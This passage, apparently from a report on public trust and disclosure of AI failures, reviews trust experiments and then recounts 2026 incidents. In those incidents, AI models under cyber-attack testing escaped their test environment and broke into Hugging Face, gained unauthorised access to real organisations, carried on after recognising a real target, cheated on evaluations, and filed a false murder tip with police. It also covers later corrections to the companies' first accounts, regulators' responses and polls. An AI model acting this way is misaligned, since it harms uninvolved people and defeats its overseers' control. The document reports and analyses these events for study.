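In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who read the warning and then worked without the AI trusted AI in healthcare less (5.79 on a nine-point scale) than those who read the same warning and used the AI (6.24), even though it made mistakes. The experiment had no group with neither the warning nor the AI, so the warning may not be the reason. Perhaps people liked getting help that was right five times out of six.

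Several of these studies deceived their participants, but none measured how people reacted to learning of the deception. Peters and Scharlau's AI was fake, and Ibrahim and colleagues had told their chatbot to flatter people. Both teams revealed this at the end, as ethics rules require, but only after they had finished asking questions. Another round of questions would have been easy to add, and would have shown how people judge an operator when they discover that they have been in a trial of something other than what they thought.

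### Telling people about drawbacks

Bad news about a technology can include the drawbacks of a medicine as well as the limits of a machine. For *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments, with the analysis fixed in advance, on nationally representative samples totalling more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read specific favourable or unfavourable information.

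People who read an open account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and it left people with less trust in the authorities and more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

This split fits the worked example of Anna and Ben, in which Ben's warning made him expect more failures and think better of the maker. It also helps explain the chatbot labels, which lowered both kinds of trust. Petersen and colleagues asked about the authorities who spoke, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot that the label described. A frank warning can make the thing look worse and the speaker look better, so whether researchers find that openness lowers or raises trust can depend on which of the two they ask about.

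Petersen and colleagues' result also has limits. Their participants read about known drawbacks before anyone had come to harm, so the result concerns the time before an accident. Health authorities, unlike companies, do not usually profit from each dose. A company that admits a fault in its own product may get less credit than a health authority, because people can suspect that its lawyers insisted, or more, because the admission goes against its interests.

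### Owning up first

After a failure, an operator can still choose to break the news itself. Lawyers have long advised clients to bring up damaging facts before the other side does, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested it in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. They gave 257 students one of three versions of a criminal trial. In one, the damaging evidence about the defendant did not come up. In another, the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third, the defence lawyer mentioned it first and the prosecutor repeated it. A second experiment used a civil case and 148 students. In both experiments, the evidence did less damage when the side it hurt raised it first.

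Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) applied the idea to organisations in *Stealing thunder*. Participants found an organisation more credible when it announced its own crisis than when someone else revealed it, and the more credible they found the organisation, the less severe they thought the crisis was. The second finding suggests that honesty about an incident can change how bad it seems.

People seem to dislike the tactic when they recognise it. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* that it stopped working once the opposing lawyer pointed it out to the jurors. A company that discloses a crash in a polished statement runs the same risk if a journalist describes the statement as damage control.

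The experiments favour self-disclosure over being found out, but they provide much less evidence on how self-disclosure compares with a secret that is never exposed. If an operator loses one unit of trust by announcing a fault and two by being exposed, silence loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance is usually much higher than that after a crash on a public street, as Cruise discovered when another agency told the California DMV about the dragging, but it may be close to zero after a fault on a closed test range.

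Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people assemble puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved off without picking up the piece. The robot then either carried on as though nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or explained exactly what had happened and fixed the mistake if anything still needed fixing.

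People rated the robots that acknowledged their failures higher than the ones that did not, especially when the robot had misplaced or dropped a piece. Even the vague admission helped, though it left the person to fix the problem, so the repair cannot account for the whole benefit. The robots also lost less trust and seemed less stupid when they repeated the same failure than when they failed in a new way each time. Slovic's idea of signal value offers an explanation, since a new kind of fault suggests that there may be others, which a repeated fault does not.

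Promising improvement after a failure is riskier than admitting the failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues mention a study by Nesset and others in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded. A test programme that is bound to have further incidents would do well to explain the latest one without promising that there won't be another.

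In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people pairs of chatbot apologies and asked which they preferred. Participants generally chose the apology that explained the error, but they leaned towards one that acknowledged the hurt after a sexist career suggestion and had no clear preference after the chatbot invented a reference. Every chatbot apologised and then corrected itself, so the results compare ways of apologising but do not show whether an apology restores trust.

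People's prior knowledge also affects how they react to an error. Wang, Anyi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating AI Fallibility*, showed students descriptions of their own personalities that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the descriptions themselves and had deliberately made them wrong for half of the students. In interviews, some students excused the errors and others trusted the AI over their own judgement. In a follow-up with 198 students, the change in trust after a wrong description depended partly on how much the student knew about AI. The same company warning may therefore reassure an engineer and alarm a neighbour, or the reverse.

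### Whether people object to experiments as such

The bad news so far has been about a fault, but Meyer and colleagues (2019) asked whether people also mind being part of a comparison. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director prints it on the doctors' badges, some that the director hangs it on posters, and some that the director randomly assigns patients to one of these two arrangements, planning to keep whichever works better.

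People often rated the experiment as inappropriate even though others had rated each arrangement as appropriate. The pattern appeared in nine areas, including the design of self-driving cars, and was as strong among educated people and relevant professionals as among other people. Meyer and colleagues found that no single explanation accounted for the whole effect. Some people thought the director needed consent to try something on half of the patients, though not to impose it on all of them. Others thought experts should already know what works.

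If they are right, companies have an incentive to avoid running trials or announcing them. A firm that puts an untested feature into every car may meet less resistance than one that tests it carefully on half of them, and using the word "trial" on a notice would reduce public support before anything had gone wrong.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn dispute this. In *Critical Condition* (2020), a paper with six studies, they asked people to judge either a company's policy changes or an experiment testing them. When people found all the changes acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they disliked one of the changes, they disliked the experiment less than that change. The researchers argue that people who protest against an experiment are protesting against something the company did in it.

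In a 2019 reply to Meyer and colleagues, the same three researchers also showed how averages could produce the result without anybody disliking experiments. They called this the minimum mean paradox. Suppose, with invented ratings from 1 to 5, that half of the public gives badges a 5 and posters a 3, and the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 4. If everybody rates an experiment comparing the two the same as the policy they like less, they all give it a 3. The experiment then scores a full point below either policy, although nobody rates it lower than both.

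Meyer's group tested this by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment comparing them, in five preregistered studies with 1,955 participants (Heck and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*). People often disapproved of the experiment although they approved of both policies, which the paradox cannot explain. The arithmetic may still inflate the effect in the original studies, but some people seem to object to experiments as such.

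The dispute matters to companies deciding what to call their tests. In one AAA poll, some drivers who did not expect to feel less safe sharing freeways with self-driving cars still did not favour the tests. They may dislike testing, or they may think of freeways and city streets differently, and the poll results are consistent with both explanations.

Neither side of the dispute studied quite the situation that a bystander is in. The policies in Meyer's scenarios, such as a poster, were things that people would accept as finished, whereas the makers of a car on trial do not yet consider it finished. The alternative to the test is usually no such car at all. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that participants tolerated experiments without consent, provided that the contents were harmless. This suggests that people may not much mind an undisclosed trial until it hurts somebody. None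 of these researchers asked what people thought of the secrecy of an experiment that had killed someone.

### From the laboratory to the street

Receiving the wrong can of soda is far less serious than a death like the one in Tempe, but no ethics committee would let researchers expose participants to comparable harm. Tabatabaei and colleagues chose failures that could not harm anyone. Peters and Scharlau offered €40 to their three best laboratory participants to give them something at stake, but concede that the stakes were far lower than in medicine or law. Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether people would respond to a real robot as they did to the one in the story.

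People's reactions to larger failures may differ in direction as well as strength, so these results may not scale up. When a robot warns that it may confuse two sodas and then does so, the warning makes the mistake look ordinary. If a company had warned that its cars could not predict where pedestrians would cross, and one then killed a pedestrian, the warning would prove that the company had known of the danger. The warning in Jesse Gelsinger's consent form did little to protect the researchers, because they had known more than the form said.

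Participants in these experiments also differ from bystanders in ways that matter as much as the size of the harm. They agreed to take part, were paid, and could quit by closing a browser window. They read the warning minutes before the failure, rather than on a lamp post months earlier. They usually judged only a machine, whereas a resident of Tempe could also have judged a company, a governor and a police department. They made up their minds alone, without journalists, neighbours or lawyers, so the experiments leave out social amplification.

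Some of the findings are more likely than others to hold outside the experiments. Judgments of who had been honest, as in the mock trials, do not depend much on physical danger, and jurors in real courts hear about real deaths. Petersen and colleagues' finding that a product can look worse while the authority looks better concerned a vaccine that participants might actually have been offered during a pandemic. The results about trust in a robot's competence seem least likely to hold, because a participant who watches a puzzle piece fall can try again.

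Researchers could learn more without hurting anyone by giving all participants the same realistic report of a fatal crash, and varying whether the company had put up notices along the route and whether the notices had mentioned the fault that caused the crash. This could show operators whether people judge a company more harshly for a vague notice than for none at all, which experiments with sodas cannot show.

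## AI tests that reached people who did not know

Developers and researchers have tested AI systems on members of the public who did not know about it. In 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law by giving the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients without properly telling them. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney damage. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a founder of the mental-health service Koko, announced that about 4,000 people had received supportive messages written with the help of an AI model. Critics objected that the recipients had not consented. In 2025 University of Zurich researchers told the moderators of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView that they had run AI accounts there, but only after the experiment had ended. The moderators made the matter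 public, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Those operators chose whom to expose, so they could have told people first. But in 2026, AI models under test acted on real organisations, most of which the models' developers had not meant to involve.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction, had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know whose AI was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had found no tampering with public models and datasets but was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement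 and advised users to replace their access tokens.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 20 its staff found evidence that the intruders were models they had been testing, and on July 21 the company said so publicly. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could attack computer systems. The models had got out of the test environment and taken the answers to the test from Hugging Face.

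OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face's announcement and eight days after the intrusion ended, but the technical report it published later describes problems going back to May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a security test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alarm on July 5, staff discovered that models had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on July 7. Models reached the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

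OpenAI may also have had little choice but to admit its role. When its staff contacted Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server and an account that the models had used at another company. Hugging Face might well have traced the intrusion to OpenAI without help.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. His statement is weak evidence that victims forgive a company that owns up, because it appeared in OpenAI's own announcement and OpenAI was giving Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. Not everyone was satisfied, since Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face that existed by October.

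Some commentators disliked the way OpenAI told the story. Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* called it "somewhat laughable" that OpenAI's headline presented the two companies as partners addressing a security incident. The news analysis *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* said the incident "doubles as an advertisement" for OpenAI's models. Such comments could reduce the credit OpenAI gets for its openness, since mock jurors stopped giving credit for self-disclosure once someone pointed out that it was a tactic.

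### What Anthropic found in its records

Nobody had accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of anything similar, but after OpenAI's announcement it searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

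Anthropic gave AI models exercises in breaking into a fictional network and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environment. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. In another case, a model's actions affected 15 real systems, one belonging to a security company. In the third, a model probed about 9,000 targets and broke into one. The newest model stopped when it realised its target was real.

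Anthropic found the incidents on July 24, notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27, and told the public on July 30. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one victim had gone at least about three months without knowing. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic did not name any of the three, so their customers cannot tell from the report whether it concerns them.

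Irregular told Axios that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Irregular was involved in the mistake, so its gratitude does not show how the victims felt.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, reported an incident of its own from a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as it usually did at the time, and has since changed that practice. It had less excuse than the companies for exposing bystanders, because it knew that its test environment was open.

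### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic asked one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, leaving the name and contact fields empty. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

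CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted and two days before Anthropic published its report. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police had been unaware of the incident. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

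The tip misled nobody, but the police were more critical than Hugging Face had been. In a statement, they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and demanded that technology companies prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives.

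The long delay may explain why the police complained more than Hugging Face, despite suffering less harm. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' role within ten days of the intrusion's start, while the police waited nearly twelve weeks to be told. But the police also speak for murdered people's families and have no business relationship with Anthropic to protect, so the delay may not have been the main reason.

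The false tip was one of several episodes in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

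### Discovery by outsiders and self-disclosure

| Incident | Who was affected | Who discovered it | When it happened | When the public learned of the AI tester's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI found that its models were responsible | July 11–13 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic | From April | July 30 |
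| A fourth Anthropic incident | Unnamed | Anthropic | January | September 9 |
| AISI's test | Real people and organisations in nine test runs | AISI | 2026 | August 4 |
| False murder tip | Philadelphia police | Anthropic | July 18 | October 9 |

The public learned soonest of the incident that the victim noticed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion within days, before OpenAI knew it had anything to disclose. The victims of Anthropic's tests noticed little or nothing and waited months to find out what had happened. An operator has to look for incidents before it can disclose them, and Anthropic started looking only because of OpenAI's announcement, which followed Hugging Face's. Without Hugging Face's detection system, the public might have learned of these incidents much later.

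Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, because Anthropic faced much less risk of exposure. The chance that anyone would discover an unread tip form in a spam folder was probably close to zero, but Anthropic disclosed it and got headlines around the world. Its motives may have been mixed, because employees, Irregular and outside reviewers all knew about some of the July incidents, and any of them could have talked.

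A company can also avoid embarrassment by not looking for such incidents. Anthropic was able to search because it generally keeps records of its tests. A laboratory that deletes its records or never reads them would have nothing to disclose and would appear safer than Anthropic. Anthropic encouraged other AI laboratories to do similar reviews, but a count of published incidents will still be higher for the companies that searched most thoroughly.

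### Changes to the first accounts

Both companies published before they had finished investigating, and both later had to add to or correct what they had written.

| First account | Later account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 21: the models broke into Hugging Face | July 28: they had also used accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts in other tests |
| OpenAI, July 21: its security team discovered the unusual activity | Technical report: staff had seen warning signs in May, in June and in early July |
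| Anthropic, July 30: three incidents, the earliest in April | September 9: four incidents, the earliest in January |
| Anthropic, July 30: the cause was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour | August 31: the models' behaviour was also at fault |

The last change, in how Anthropic explained its incidents, matters most for trust. In July, Anthropic listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, and argued that its own models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also faulted the models for explaining away signs that the systems were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Readers could reasonably suspect that the first explanation was self-serving, but Anthropic corrected it itself, and the July report had already included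 the evidence that one model carried on after recognising a real target.

The change also affects what people infer about AI from the incidents. A misconfigured network suggests staff carelessness, which a company can reduce through better supervision. The incidents have a higher signal value if models ignored signs of harm, because this suggests that other models may do the same elsewhere. By admitting that models ignored these signs, Anthropic may have gained trust in its honesty while losing trust in its competence.

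Anthropic missed the fourth incident partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. For that reason, and because there were so many records, it relied on AI agents for its first search, which overlooked one set of transcripts. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to review the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other incidents as severe.

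A slower company might have published one complete report in September and avoided the correction, but the victims would have waited six more weeks for a warning. Anthropic could have avoided this choice by notifying the victims at once and telling the public later. But its quick public report let other laboratories check their own tests sooner.

It is difficult to tell how much the corrections harmed either company, but they did bring renewed coverage. When Anthropic announced the January incident, Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* also mentioned the earlier three incidents and the company's description of them as an "operational failure". Not every correction made the companies look worse. Axios corrected its story on the July incidents to clarify that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped" from their test environment.

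Cruise also gave incomplete accounts of an incident, but it had video of what it left out. There is no similar evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic knew the missing facts when they published their first accounts, except possibly that some OpenAI staff had known about the June and July alarms. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the models' earlier activity, which is plausible in a large company but reflects badly on its internal communication.

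### The official response

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent both companies requests for information in October after judging their voluntary published reports insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin and said their subjects included security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

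The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission wants to know more about the breaches, including whether they affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

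The AI Act may not apply because it exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. The Commission also gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, after the Hugging Face intrusion and the incidents that Anthropic reported in July.

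The research exemption resembles the gap in Arizona, where Uber's unfinished car faced few rules. Developers need freedom to experiment, and the exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside the laboratory. But it leaves bystanders the least protected, because it relaxes developers' duties when they know least about what their systems will do. It would protect bystanders better if it ended as soon as a test reached anyone outside the laboratory.

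In the United States, the disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to Prokerala.

So far, self-disclosure has brought Anthropic no visible leniency. It reported incidents that most of the victims had not noticed, and the Commission sent it the same kind of request it sent OpenAI, whose victim had raised the alarm. The Commission could still treat the two companies differently when it decides whether to open cases and how large any fines should be. If regulators give no credit for self-disclosure, other companies may search their records less carefully. Regulators could avoid this by penalising late discovery and concealment more heavily than incidents that companies report promptly.

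Regulators could also have good reason not to be lenient. Their main concern is whether a company can contain its models, and being honest about a failure does not fix it. California's DMV likewise suspended Cruise partly for safety reasons.

### Telling people afterwards and beforehand

OpenAI said it published to help people who defend computer systems understand what had happened and what AI models can now do. Anthropic said it thinks it is important to be open about what its models do in testing, and it plans to publish separate reports on their behaviour more often. If White and Eiser's findings about nuclear plants apply to AI, a policy of openness would earn more trust than handling one incident well.

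The strongest reason to notify affected organisations is that they need to protect themselves, whatever the effect on trust in the company or its reputation. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July report did not know that anyone had been in their systems, so they could not fix the weaknesses or replace stolen credentials. By this argument, a company must notify victims but not necessarily the public, which is one reason Anthropic could justify leaving out names.

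People who think outsiders should have been told about the tests beforehand can point out that the danger was already known. Before July, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model got out of a test environment and emailed a researcher (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AISI found all five leading models it tested had tried to cheat on its security exercises, at rates of 8 to 14%. Attacking a system other than the intended target was among the most common ways of cheating. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who regards AI models as ultimately uncontrollable, told Kahn and Forlini that he expected more such incidents. To those who favor disclosure, a company that tests attack skills with reduced safeguards imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

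The public could already have read that AI companies run such tests. Anthropic has run them since February 2025 and includes results in the documents it publishes with its models. But outsiders did not know that the tests could reach them, or that OpenAI's staff had already seen models get out. Tempe's residents were in a similar position before Uber's crash.

A company can warn people about a test only if it knows who might be affected. OpenAI and Anthropic believed their test environments were sealed, and one organisation became a target only because a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. A general notice to website owners would not have helped.

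The objection is much weaker for AISI's exercise and for the test that produced the murder tip, because the testers knew that the models could act on the live internet. Anthropic could have used only copies of real web pages, or pages whose owners had agreed. AISI could have kept its exercise off the internet, as it does now. The main reason for not doing this is realism, much as makers of self-driving cars worry that other drivers would not behave normally around marked cars. Anthropic argues that AI developers need to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk to outsiders.

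The Hugging Face case shows that simply giving notice of a test might achieve little. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on July 17, the day after the intrusion became public, and neither connected the intrusion with OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face would have needed a way to recognise a test model, such as an identifying label on its internet traffic, like the number on a test car. OpenAI would have needed to check its own tests as soon as it heard that an unknown AI agent had attacked somebody. A label might still have failed, because the models got out by a route that OpenAI had not planned, and their traffic might no longer have carried it.

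The companies have so far concentrated on prevention, which the Philadelphia police also asked for. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the tests off the internet by default, check this before every test, tell the model what is out of bounds, and have a monitor stop any run that goes too far. None of these practices requires testers to tell outsiders anything in advance, so if the precautions fail, the people affected will again find out afterwards.

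## Public opinion and AI safety policy after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic notified the organisations their models had broken into, but everyone else learned of the incidents from the news. Pollsters asked Americans about AI throughout 2026, and the results might show whether the news changed people's trust in AI companies or their support for the safety agenda, meaning the effort to have AI tested, monitored and regulated to prevent serious harm. As with the surveys about self-driving cars, though, few pollsters asked the same question before and after the incidents.

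### Opinion before OpenAI's admission

Most Americans already wanted stricter AI rules when OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of 1,690 adults surveyed on June 18 and 19 supported requiring AI companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

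These figures probably overstate how settled people's views were. The answers on publishing test results add up to 100% with nobody recorded as unsure, which suggests that people with no opinion had to pick a side. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed largely the same people in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the center's report, found that the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, which is too large a change to be due to chance. This twelve-point rise took place over about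 four months, before OpenAI had admitted anything, so a shift of that size after July would not by itself suggest that the incidents caused it.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Trust in the companies was also low. Earlier in the year, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Verasight found that 43% thought the industry's proposed rules were meant mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

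Support for publishing test results could rise by at most 11 more points. The safety agenda had more to gain if people came to believe the danger was real, or to care about it more than about other issues.

### Questions asked more than once

Pollsters asked most consistently about the pace of AI development. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. On July 25–27, four to six days after OpenAI's admission, 63% thought so. The small drop could be due to chance, but the polls show no large immediate rise in concern about the pace of AI.

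Comparing polls that worded their questions differently makes opinion seem to have moved more than it did. In February, 63% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov reported 71% in May. In September the figure was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, presented in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no definite answer.

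| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with a definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

YouGov's 71% in early May seems to have come from a question with no "not sure" option. When unsure answers are excluded, the September result is the lowest in the table. AP-NORC may have got a lower figure because of its wording or how it recruited people, but the table contains no evidence that the incidents made more Americans think AI was moving too fast.

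Opinion on AI may have become more divided by party. Between YouGov's two matching polls, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% to 56% among Republicans and from 71% to 68% among Democrats, widening the gap from 5 points to 12. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center after its spring survey, had called the relative lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking". By September, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story.

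In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). When Quinnipiac repeated the question at the end of September, the figure was 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The large rise came before the incidents, and the figure changed little through them.

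*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, from a team led by Rutgers University, describes 5,154 interviews conducted between July 5 and August 1. OpenAI made its admission on July 21, partway through the survey. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46%, almost the same as in late 2024, but it had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The researchers could still compare people interviewed before and after the admission. They would have to check that the two groups were otherwise alike, and many of the later respondents would not have heard the news.

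### September's warnings and October's recovery

By September, much more than the July incidents could have affected public opinion. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. It found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March but only three points above August. With samples of that size, a difference of less than about four points could easily be chance. In the same poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

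Lange mentions OpenAI's models and several newer reasons for alarm. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned that month, fearing that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, had put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Large AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents said they had followed that news. Similar polls came out in the same weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its results as a response to that week's warnings.

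The July incidents may have helped prompt the warnings. If so, they affected opinion indirectly, through researchers and executives who had more influence on the public than the incidents did. Polls taken after both the incidents and the warnings cannot separate their effects.

Whatever caused the pessimism about AI, some of it soon faded. Navigator Research measures net favourability, the share of people with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable one. In September it was −9 (42% to 51%). By October 1–5 it was +1 (46% to 45%), according to *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). The net figure exaggerates the movement because it combines a four-point rise in favourable views with a six-point fall in unfavourable ones.

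Men aged 55 and over moved the most of the groups that Navigator singled out, from −10 to +12. Republicans went from −1 to +15, close to their +17 in December 2025. Between the two surveys, President Trump hosted technology executives at a summit and argued that AI companies should "self-regulate". Republicans may have followed Trump, or the effect of the September warnings may have faded. Trump's executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" is a less likely cause, since 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

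### Whom the British blamed

YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for incidents in which AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests. 56% chose the company that had built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the organisation whose systems the AI had entered.

Among possible remedies, 64% of respondents supported legal liability for the companies, 61% stricter government regulation of testing, 42% independent audits, and 24% voluntary codes or self-regulation. Support for audits looks much weaker than in Verasight's poll, where 89% of Americans supported independent review, but the British respondents seem to have picked their favourites from a list, while the Americans judged each rule separately. YouGov asked nothing comparable before July, so these preferences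 may predate the incidents. It also did not ask whether the companies should have told people about the tests.

### Focus groups that heard about Hugging Face

The research firm Engagious took the closest look at how people reacted to the incident itself. It ran dial tests, in which focus group members listen to a script and turn a dial to record how they feel about each passage. The participants were conservative and liberal men and women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20.

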